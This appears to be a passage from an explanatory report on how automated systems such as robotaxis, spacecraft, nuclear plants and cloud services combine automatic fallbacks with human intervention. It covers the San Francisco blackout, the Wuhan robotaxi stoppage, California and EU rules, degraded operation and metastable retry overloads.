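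Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, less than half the average from the mainly simulated studies. The drivers may already have been watching the road, which could explain the difference, because somebody watching a film would have to look up first.

A driver can take over quickly and still do it badly. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that the analysis of 129 studies covered how quickly drivers took over, not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane would lower the average time. Two of the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss recommend far more time than the average driver uses. According to one, less than seven seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver; according to the other,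 ten seconds is adequate.

### Remote operators

Remote operators have a harder task than drivers in the car because they have to receive the notification, connect, and understand a road they have seen only through cameras. Cruise's remote assistants had no time to do this before the car began to pull over.

Recent experiments with people in this role are much smaller than the body of work on drivers. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of controlling automated vehicles remotely at road works, with 23 rather young participants. They used a single monitor, and the simulated road was fairly straight and in ideal condition. The paper presents its data as a best-case baseline and calls for tests with older people, longer sessions and real vehicles.

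In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 licensed drivers took over a simulated car through the console of a surgical robot, which gave them a limited view of their surroundings. The experimenters varied whether the alarm was genuine and whether a car was coming in the other lane. False alarms are worth testing because an operator who swerves to avoid a non-existent obstacle may hit a real car.

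In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people observed and reported hazards. In one scenario they monitored a road vehicle with eight others around it, and in the other a drone with 14 others at three heights. They had four camera views and wore a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was. They never had to control the vehicle, so the experiment covers only the part of an intervention that comes before any action.

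Samples of this size can show how quickly typical operators react, but not how slow the slowest ones are. If one operator in 20 reacts dangerously slowly, a study of 18 people has a 40% chance of including none of them. Even a study of 100 people would probably include only about five. A company that answers thousands of requests a day would meet such operators constantly, and its records could show how long they take.

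### The stopped school bus

A remote operator can also give the wrong answer despite having enough time. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so state law required drivers in both directions to stop. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

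Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Michigan replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, making six vehicles in all, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered "No". It is therefore too early to blame carelessness, a poor picture or the layout of the agent's screen. The agent might also have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading. Waymo had already recalled its software in December over similar incidents.

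The car had been behaving correctly until the agent, for whatever reason, wrongly answered "No". Letting one answer override the software is a weak arrangement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the bus has its signals on, and agents answer such questions wrongly one time in 100. Out of 1,000 such stops, the signals are on in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 9 of them. The signals are off in the other 100, and agents correctly answer "No" in 99. So 9 of the 108 "No" answers are wrong, and when the software receives a "No", there is still a 1 in 12 chance that children are boarding.

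With those odds, the car should wait or send the question to a second agent. Waiting for a bus delays the car by perhaps a minute. The agent's answer should count for more when the software can barely identify what the car has detected, because there is then less evidence that the answer could contradict.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, recommend that designers look for such problems before building a system, by listing every exchange between person and machine and asking how it could fail. In their fictional example, software advises air traffic controllers on the order in which aircraft should land. The advice could change too often, make no sense to the controller or take too long to understand. After several incomprehensible recommendations, a controller might start ignoring them all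 or accept them without understanding them. Their detailed example deals with advice from the machine to the person, but the failure in Austin was in communication from the person to the machine.

### Voyager 1

People handle failures best when the system can wait for a fix. Voyager 1, a NASA spacecraft launched in 1977, was more than 24 billion kilometres from Earth in November 2023 when it stopped sending readable data about its condition and its scientific measurements. It still transmitted a radio signal and carried out commands.

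The engineers suspected the computer that packages the data for transmission. In March 2024 they sent a command meant to make it try different parts of its software, in case it could skip a damaged section. The returning signal was different but still not in the normal format. An engineer with the network of antennas that communicates with distant spacecraft decoded it and found that it included a copy of the computer's entire memory.

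The team compared this copy with an earlier one, found that about 3% of the memory was corrupted, and traced the damage to a single chip. They could not determine whether a particle from space had hit the chip or it had worn out, and they could not replace it. No other part of the memory had enough free space for all the software the chip had held, so they divided the code into pieces, stored them in different places, and corrected the references between them so that they would still work together.

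A command took about 22.5 hours to reach the craft, and the reply took just as long. On 18 April the team sent the first piece of code, which packaged information about the craft's condition, and two days later they received readable data for the first time in five months. By June all four working science instruments were returning usable data.

Engineers could repair Voyager 1 because its original designers had allowed its software to be changed from Earth, but the designers had not prepared a response to this fault. The engineers had to interpret an unfamiliar signal, search decades-old documents and invent a new arrangement of the memory. This took five months, and the repair would have come too late if the craft had been unable to keep itself safe for more than a day.

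### Speed, attention and context

Bainbridge decides which failures to leave to people by how quickly they develop. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the system needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the system. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, operators can sometimes gain time with a manual response practised until it needs no thought. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* cites a study in which automation similarly seemed better suited to time-critical failures and people to most others.

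People also cannot watch for rare failures indefinitely. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a source of information for only about half an hour when little was happening. She concludes that operators need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean.

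An operator is a poor backup for a monitor that misses a fault, because the software can hide the fault by correcting for it. If a delivery vehicle's steering begins to pull to the right, the software may keep the vehicle driving straight until it can correct no further. Until then, an operator watching the video would see nothing wrong. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously and watch for unusual corrections as well as unusual results.

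People can bring knowledge that the designers did not put into the system. An operator looking through a stopped vehicle's camera can see that it is blocking a fire station and order it to move, even if the vehicle's specification doesn't cover fire stations.

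## How automatic response and human intervention are combined

In a system that uses both, the automatic response usually comes first. It puts the system into a condition that is acceptable for a while, and a person then deals with whatever is left. The grace period is how long the condition stays acceptable without help. The combination works only if

grace period > time to notice + time to wait for a free person + time to understand + time to act.

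Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery vehicle stops in a narrow side street, where it can stand for ten minutes before other drivers start squeezing past on the pavement. Its alert reaches the operations room in ten seconds. An operator becomes free one minute later, takes two minutes to work out what happened and three more to restart the vehicle. The total is 6 minutes 10 seconds, which is soon enough. On a busier night, the operator works just as fast but takes five minutes to become free, so the total rises to 10 minutes 10 seconds, which is too late.

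The grace period depends on where the system is and what happens around it. The same vehicle on a level crossing has only until the next train, and in the side street it no longer has ten minutes if an ambulance comes up behind. A designer therefore has to use the grace period for the worst place where the vehicle might stop, or prevent it from stopping there. The times on the right-hand side of the condition also vary. The slowest drivers in takeover experiments needed several times the average, so an average response time is unsafe to plan with.

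Designers also have to decide what the system does if nobody answers. Waiting indefinitely is safe only where the vehicle can stay stopped. The alternative is a second automatic response when a timer runs out, such as pulling into a side road. But moving automatically can also be dangerous, as it was when the Cruise car moved off with a woman underneath it.

### The 30-minute rule in nuclear plants

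Nuclear regulators have made the grace period a design rule. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), in its reference levels for existing reactors, calls for automatic or passive safety functions, so that operators do not need to act in the first 30 minutes after the event that starts an accident. A plant may rely on earlier operator action only if the company running it can justify this. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 instead sets minimum times that depend on the type of event and the actions operators have to take.

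The rule requires designers to ensure that the system can get through the first half hour without human action. If an analysis shows that staff would have to open a valve after ten minutes, designers usually automate the valve or enlarge a water tank rather than train staff to act faster.

But it does not forbid people to act during the 30 minutes, and the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling within three minutes. Half an hour also does not guarantee that anyone will understand the accident, since the leak there went on for more than two hours.

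Few road vehicles could meet such a rule. A car can wait 30 minutes if it is parked off the road but not if it is in the middle of a junction, so a robotaxi company has to get its vehicles out of traffic automatically or have people available much sooner.

### Why the failure probabilities do not simply multiply

Suppose the automatic response fails on 1% of the occasions when it is needed, and people fail to put things right 10% of the time. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that harm follows in 0.1% of cases. The correct calculation is

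P(harm) = P(automation fails) × P(people fail, given that the automation has failed).

The second factor is 10% only if people do as well in situations the automation failed to handle as they do in general. If those situations are confusing enough that people fail half the time, harm occurs in 0.5% of demands, or 50 in 10,000 instead of 10.

Some dependence is likely. An operator who looks at fog through the vehicle's own camera has no better view than the software has. A situation might also be hard for a person for the same reason it was hard for the software, much as two independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Sometimes the dependence is negative, because people easily handle some situations that the specification left out, such as a vehicle blocking a fire station.

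A company's own statistics can easily lead it to overlook that operators err more often in the situations its automation mishandles. Suppose that operators review 10,000 situations, of which the automation has mishandled 100. They err in 1% of the 9,900 it handled correctly and in half of the 100 it mishandled. That makes 149 errors, an overall error rate of about 1.5%. Multiplying this by the automation's 1% error rate suggests harm in about 0.015% of cases, but the true figure is 0.5%, because the automation and the operator both fail in 50 of the 10,000. To find the true figure, the company has to test its operators on the situations that the software mishandled.

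An event that causes problems for many vehicles at once also creates a queue for help, so operators can fail at the same time as the automation even if they never give a wrong answer.

### A staffing calculation

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles with 25 remote agents, a vehicle that needs help stops and sends a request, which takes an agent one minute to answer. Together, the agents can therefore answer 25 requests a minute.

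On an ordinary day, each vehicle sends one request an hour, which makes about 17 requests a minute in total. At that rate, a vehicle seldom has to wait for a free agent.

Then something makes every vehicle request help after every 12 minutes of driving. With all 1,000 vehicles moving, about 83 requests arrive every minute, more than three times what the agents can answer. The queue grows, but stopped vehicles send no new requests, so the growth slows. It ends when 300 vehicles are driving, because they send 25 requests a minute, which the agents can keep up with. The other 700 are stopped. At 25 answers a minute, each vehicle is stopped for 700/25 = 28 minutes and spends 27 of them in the queue.

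While every agent is busy, 1,000 vehicles share 25 answers a minute, so each vehicle gets one answer every 40 minutes. If it drives for T minutes between requests, it stands still for the other 40 − T:

| Driving time between requests | Vehicles stopped | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | About 16 | About 1 minute |
| 39 minutes | 25 | About 1 minute |
| 30 minutes | 250 | 10 minutes |
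| 20 minutes | 500 | 20 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 700 | 28 minutes |

Requests can rise 50% above their usual rate with almost no effect. Beyond that, delays grow quickly. Even a manager who had watched the service through many slightly busy evenings would have little warning of these delays.

There is also little time to react. About 250 vehicles would be standing still five minutes after the surge began, and about 400 after ten. If requests fell back to one an hour once 700 vehicles had stopped, the agents would need roughly 50 minutes to clear the queue, because the vehicles they released would keep sending ordinary requests. Parking each vehicle as soon as it got its answer would shorten this to about 33 minutes.

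The calculation assumes that all requests take equally long and that each vehicle can leave once it has its answer. During the San Francisco blackout, however, some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. In that situation, an agent who answers requests in the order they arrive could spend a minute on a car that can't move until another one does.

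### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation helped cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the car sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go first. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

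Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written on behalf of its police, fire and emergency departments as well. Together they give this sequence:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.00 | The first signals go dark; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for some hours, according to the company |
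| 2.20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in the way |
| About 3.00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power; emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| About 5.00 | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number |
| 5.14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car on the way |
| 5.28 | City staff ask the hotline to have that car moved |
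| 5.32 | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5.43 | Dispatchers call the hotline because a Waymo car is blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5.53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about that car |
| 5.55 | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again to ask when somebody will reach the car blocking the ambulance |
| 6.00–8.00 | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day |

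The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

The cars behaved as designed. A car that was uncertain how to proceed at a junction stopped and requested help, and Waymo confirms that such cars wait until an agent responds, which normally happens promptly. During the blackout on 20 December, the agents could not keep up with the requests, so some cars remained stopped at junctions. The automatic response was designed for a short wait, but the blackout lengthened the wait for every car at once.

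Waymo counted 829 cars that were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, so some later accounts, including that of SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, are wrong to describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says the count also includes delays from ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, so it can't be used to work out how often a dark signal left a car unable to proceed.

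After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The county authority found that people had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but the city recorded at least four such incidents. The city believes that it undercounted, because its staff had more urgent work than recording these incidents.

A high share of resolved stops is not very reassuring without knowing how long the stops lasted. A car that blocked an ambulance for 39 minutes and then drove on would count among the 96%. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo would not tell city supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic and had at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret.

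The city's emergency staff also had to wait. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted a total of 2 hours 36 minutes, a large majority of it on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than average that day. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo's executives himself.

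Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, during another activation of the city's emergency centre. They called it five times and spent 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo acted after a text message from the mayor. SFMTA mentions this only in a footnote, but it weakens the case for treating December as a complete surprise, even though the scale of the blackout was new.

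Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after requests began to surge. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, the company told supervisors at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that it had wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Both reasons are understandable, but in the invented fleet most of the damage occurs in the first 15 minutes, so a company that waits to see whether a surge will pass usually acts too late.

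The hearing also revealed that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge it could handle.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. The company also told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and introduced a form of triage, so agents no longer treat all problems as equally urgent.

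Marking a region is probably the most useful of these, because one decision by a person can replace hundreds of separate answers. This also makes the decision more consequential, because if somebody marks too large an area, cars may cross junctions less cautiously where the lights are still working for other drivers.

### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8.57 p.m. and responded with transport officials and Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suffer mass malfunction on Wuhan roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in the city.

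ForkLog's *Apollo Go robotaxi malfunction leads to road accidents* (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for more than an hour and that one needed half an hour to reach customer support. The doors opened, but GDN Online reported that some people hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic. Police said nobody was injured. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars hitting stopped robotaxis from behind.

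Police blamed a "system failure". Customer service staff mentioned network abnormalities, according to the trade site EVMagz, but Baidu had not officially given a cause at that point, so it is unclear whether the cars had lost a central service, a phone connection or something else.

In San Francisco, most of the driving software kept working, but too few people were available to answer its requests, whereas in Wuhan the cars themselves seem to have stopped because of a shared fault. Both companies then needed many people at once. Stopping was also a worse fallback than it would have been for a single car, because traffic can get around one stopped robotaxi, but a hundred can block the roads that recovery staff need.

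Chinese authorities responded by freezing new robotaxi licences, and Baidu suspended its Wuhan operations during the investigation, according to ArenaEV's *Why China just put the brakes on new electric robotaxis*.

### Fewer requests, more staff or proof in advance

Waymo's response to the blackout is to have its cars request human help less often. In the hypothetical fleet, this would work if it cut requests during the surge by about 70%, from one every 12 minutes of driving to one every 39. The change requires few resources, and avoiding unnecessary requests leaves agents free to help the cars that need it. Waymo has argued that the commission's rulemaking need not address any safety or reliability issue arising from the blackout.

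Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, instead calls for federal regulation of remote operations, with backup operations for catastrophic failures, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The invented fleet would need about 77 agents to prevent a backlog during its surge, three times its usual number. Most of the extra 52 would have nothing to do on an ordinary day and, if Bainbridge is right, would probably be out of practice when they were needed. Staff borrowed from other cities would be cheaper and better practised, but might be unavailable if those cities had an emergency at the same time.

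More staff would not help if the cars could not contact them. The San Francisco outage affected mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, and an earthquake could damage both much more. A car without a connection needs an automatic response that does not depend on a reply from staff.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, did not think the cars' software had failed. He called the blackout an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune (2025). The two kinds of failure overlap, because a rule that makes a car wait indefinitely is part of its software. Koopman's remedy would apply to either kind. He thinks regulators should demand some proof that a company that mishandled a blackout can handle an earthquake.

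Koopman has the strongest case of the three. Having cars ask for help less often solves the problem for dark signals, but the next surge may come from smoke, flooding or rubble in the road, and the software may have no special context for those. More staff help only up to some size of surge, which nobody outside the company knows but a test would reveal. IEC advises planning from consequences instead of causes, so the test need not reproduce an earthquake. The consequence here is that hundreds of cars ask for help at once while the phone lines are busy. A company could simulate those requests, have its real agents answer them and measure how long the last car waits.

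San Francisco asked the state to have companies write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, consult the city about them, and test them in tabletop exercises and sometimes on the road. The city also wants data on the number, duration and location of stoppages, because it can't judge the plans without it. After another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, the mayor asked the state for tighter rules, KQED reported.

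### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains general duties on both halves of the combination, for AI systems that it classes as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

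Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers may achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require any particular fallback.

Neither article sets a response time or staffing level. A provider could install a good stop button but have no staff available to press it within the grace period. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether such oversight counts as effective.

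The articles were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as software for screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The articles mostly do not cover road vehicles, which the Act leaves to EU vehicle legislation. The Act only requires the Commission to take these duties into account when it writes new rules under that legislation.

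### California's rules on remote operation

California's requirements are much more specific. The state's DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, and some took effect immediately. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), autonomous vehicle companies in California must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Each year, companies must also update their plans for dealing with first responders. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

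These limits are far shorter than the delays in San Francisco, but they cover only part of the grace-period condition. An agent who answers the phone in 20 seconds has shortened the wait for a person but has not yet moved the car. The two-minute rule has a similar weakness. After companies objected to an earlier draft, the DMV changed its definition of an area to avoid so that a manufacturer "must issue direction" to its vehicles, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. A car stuck at a junction may receive the direction in time and still not move, although the DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars remain in the area.

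California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* sets training and qualification requirements for remote drivers and for remote assistants, who advise the vehicle. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* extends these requirements from test vehicles to those in commercial service.

To get a permit, a company also has to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk. For driverless vehicles, the description must cover:

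- the conditions that trigger a request for remote assistance, and the response times;
- the data that the remote assistant receives, and how it helps them understand the situation;
- the average and maximum delay in communication between vehicle and assistant;
- how the company trains its remote staff;
- how it tests its plans for responding to incidents, for example with simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises.

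This provides some of the proof that Koopman wants, though how much depends on what the DMV accepts. The response times matter more than the maximum communication delay, which measures the data link and excludes time spent in a queue. If a company reported only its average response time on a normal day, that figure would not show how long responses take in a blackout. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the DMV has considerable discretion over permits and that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk". Companies must also report system failures and immobilised vehicles.

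In October, Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that a further California measure penalises companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late might have led to a penalty under this rule, but blocking a fire engine for 25 minutes would not, even though that is a long delay in a fire.

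The DMV's power to restrict a company's operations may be more effective than fines. The DMV can limit how many vehicles a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. In October 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). It could also cap a fleet at the size the company's remote staff can handle in a surge. For the hypothetical company with 25 agents and a request every 12 minutes, the cap would be about 325 vehicles.

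## Resuming operation at reduced capability

A robotaxi company allowed to run only 325 of its 1,000 cars is in degraded operation. It still carries passengers, but within a deliberate limit. This differs from a safe state, in which a car waits and provides no service, and from full recovery, after which the system can again do everything it could before the failure.

A system has fully recovered only when it can survive the next fault. A vehicle with two steering motors drives just as well on one, so its passengers would not notice if the other failed. But the vehicle would have lost its spare, and it would not be fully recovered until a mechanic replaced the failed motor.

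### The boundary of a degraded mode

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots and other machines that act physically, proposes a deployment framework in which a degraded mode needs an explicit boundary and should not count as normal operation with poorer performance. In a degraded mode, the machine might drive more slowly, work in a smaller area, stop using a skill that depends on a failed sensor, or continue only under constant supervision. The framework is a non-binding proposal based on earlier research, not a test result.

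Suppose a delivery vehicle loses its long-range distance sensor but still has a short-range one. Its degraded mode could have this boundary:

| Question | Boundary |
|---|---|
| What may it do? | Return to the depot at up to 25 km/h, without accepting new parcels |
| Where? | On dry streets that the company has approved for this mode |
| For how long? | One hour, after which it parks and waits for collection |
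| Under whose supervision? | One named operator, who watches no other vehicle |

An instruction to "drive slowly" would be too vague. Suppose the short-range sensor detects obstacles 12 metres ahead, the response takes 0.8 seconds and the brakes slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second each second. A vehicle travelling at 7 metres per second (25 km/h) then stops within 10.5 metres. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, it needs 15.4 metres and hits the obstacle. The boundary therefore has to specify the weather as well as the speed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly rejects labels such as "indoor operation" because they omit factors that affect risk, including the robot's tools, its load and how close people are.

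The time limit matters because a degraded system often has less protection against another fault. In the earlier example, a vehicle with a single steering motor lost its steering on one journey in 1,000. That risk may be acceptable for the drive back to the depot, but over another 50 journeys it adds up to about 5%. Without a time limit, the company could easily keep postponing the repair because the vehicle seems to drive normally.

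A degraded mode can also apply to a whole fleet, as when California barred Waymo's cars from freeways but not from other roads.

### The resumption sequence

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a machine should resume only after someone or something has resolved the problem, restored the conditions its task depends on and renewed its authority to act. Adding a gradual restart and a way back gives seven steps. For a parked delivery vehicle whose distance sensor had frozen, they might be:

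1. **Confirm that the condition has ended.** The operator checks that the sensor's readings vary again.
2. **Restore a known state.** The operator restarts the computer, which clears the false distance from its memory, and the vehicle determines its position afresh.
3. **Check the preconditions.** The brakes, the data link and the emergency stop all work, and the recipient still wants the parcel.
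4. **Renew authority.** The operator permits the vehicle to leave, and the log records who gave permission, when and on what information.
5. **Restart in stages.** The vehicle drives to the end of the street at walking pace, continues at 25 km/h and only later returns to normal speed.
6. **Watch.** The monitor looks for repeated readings, and the operator keeps the vehicle on screen for the first few minutes.
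7. **Fall back if the signs return.** If the sensor freezes again, the vehicle parks without waiting for anyone to discuss it.

The first step is hard when a fault comes and goes. If a loose connector interrupts the sensor once an hour on average, there is an 85% chance that the sensor will work for the next ten minutes without any repair. The operator would need to see about three hours of good readings before the chance of getting them with the fault still present fell below 5%. Even those readings could mislead if the vehicle was parked, because nothing would have shaken the connector. Finding the loose connector is usually quicker and more convincing than waiting to see whether the sensor fails again.

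After the check in the framework's third step, the system may allow a task, restrict it, refuse it or refer the decision to someone else. A vehicle with one failed sensor could therefore resume in a degraded mode. The framework also calls for these checks to continue during the task, since a condition that held at the start may not last.

Renewing authority prevents misunderstandings about what a restart permits. For example, an operator might restart a vehicle and expect it to wait, but its software might treat a successful restart as permission to leave while a mechanic is still underneath. The framework calls for an explicit transfer of control and a record of whether the recipient accepted it, because otherwise each party may expect the other to act.

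A system can sometimes resume without a person's approval. For example, a car that paused for a plastic bag can drive on once the bag has blown away. Under the framework, a system may recover automatically from specified problems in conditions where someone has validated that recovery. A person should approve the restart after an unexplained failure, because the software that would otherwise approve it may contain the fault.

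### Limits on automatic retries

A system that keeps trying the same recovery can do damage. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for a limit on repeated attempts because they add wear, delay, unwanted contact and work for people. For example, a robot arm that pulls 20 times at a jammed box may break the box or itself.

Each failed retry is also evidence that the fault is permanent. Suppose that 10% of faults are permanent and that a retry clears a temporary fault half the time. After three failed retries, the chance that the fault is permanent is 47%, and after five it is 78%. With a limit of three to five retries, the system would clear most temporary faults and pass the remaining faults to a person or a different automatic response.

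A limit for each machine is not enough when thousands of them depend on the same service, because their retries can overload it.

### Self-sustaining overload

A computer service can stay down after the original problem has gone because its users' software keeps resending unanswered requests. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) called this pattern metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. It occurs only when the service is already busy enough to be vulnerable, a trigger temporarily overloads it, and some effect such as retrying keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

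In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) extended this account and looked for real cases. Their slides describe a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Background work on its computers temporarily reduces its capacity to 600, so some requests go unanswered. The users' software sends them again, and the load rises to 1,400. When the background work ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but 1,400 requests a second are still arriving, so requests keep failing and the software keeps resending them.

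Restoring the capacity and waiting will not end this failure. If the software sends every request twice, the service can keep up only when fewer than 500 new requests arrive each second, even though it easily handled 700 before the failure. Operators therefore have to turn away users whom the repaired service could normally serve. Charapko (2024) gives a similar example in which the load has to fall from its normal 750 to below 500. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a mathematical model of retries in which a single server in this condition does almost no useful work long after the trigger has gone.

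A restart can itself trigger an overload. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, a fast store of recent answers, answers 90% of requests, so the service can handle 3,000 a second. If a restart empties the cache and all users return at once, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Operators would have to admit about 300 requests a second at first and raise the limit as the cache fills, which is one reason to restart in stages.

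Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, identified 21 apparent metastable failures, and added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases, and engineers directly cut the load in more than 55%. The failures most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, though one outage at IBM lasted more than three days. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable failures. Long and serious failures are overrepresented in the sample because companies seldom publish reports on small ones. Some reports also left out details, so Huang and colleagues had to judge which failures counted.

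Limiting the total number of retries works better than limiting each user's retries. In the example, allowing each user one retry would not have prevented the overload, since the load could still have doubled from 700 requests to 1,400. Allowing one retry for every ten original requests would have limited the load to 770.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that limiting the number of retries does not remove the danger. In the paper's model, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, and the users' software repeats any request left unanswered for four steps. The server recovers from a mild surge. After a more severe one, the backlog grows without limit even after new requests return to 30 per step, partly because the server processes retries of requests it has already answered.

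Farahbakhsh and colleagues recommend two changes. The users' software can wait longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. A better option is for the server to handle original requests before retries, which avoids the extra delay. They consider cutting the load an inferior remedy because it treats the symptom. That is a good argument about how to design a service, but operators whose service is already stuck may have no other option. The two changes also need testing at scale, since Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe their method as a first step towards production software.

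They trace the failure to how the parts interact. After a disturbance, each part acts to stabilise itself, which disturbs another part, so engineers who test the parts separately may find nothing wrong. The result can be oscillation rather than overload, as on a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept going up and down.

Brooker (2021) considers the work of Bronson and colleagues important but thinks they overstate its novelty, because control engineers and people in health care already knew of similar problems. The robotaxi fleet with 25 remote agents could also have a similar problem if its stopped cars repeated their requests. If 700 waiting cars each repeated their request every five minutes, and the agents could not recognise the repeats, the agents would receive 140 more requests per minute.

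### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, databases and other services to companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure in its Northern Virginia region disrupted many of these services for about fourteen and a half hours. It also crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how the failure happened.

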